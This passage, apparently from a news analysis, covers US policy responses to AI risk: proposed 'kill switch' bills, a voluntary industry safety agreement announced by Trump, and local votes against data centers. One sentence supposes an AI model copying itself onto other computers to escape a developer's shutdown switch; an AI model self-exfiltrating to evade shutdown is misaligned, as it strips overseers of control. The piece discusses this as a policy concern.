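Public alarm is more likely to produce a measure that looks like action. In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill to require a "kill switch", and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran already had such a bill. Voters like the idea. But a switch in the developer's data center wouldn't stop a model that had already copied itself onto somebody else's computers, so such a bill would also need strict testing and containment rules. The anonymous Democrat said one reason to support a special committee on AI was that it could "do that work for me".

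The clearest federal result so far is even weaker. Around the start of October, Trump said that several leading AI developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. The agreement is voluntary and sets no consequences for companies that break it, according to 商傳媒. It let Trump, who had called the danger a hoax, respond to public concern without asking Congress to act.

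Local votes on data centers are binding, but they don't address the risk of AI catastrophe. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups described the buildings as "soulless", and some feared surveillance. Persily thinks AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks added to the anxiety behind such votes. A town that blocks a data center may protect its water and electricity supply, but the company can train the same model elsewhere with no more testing than before.
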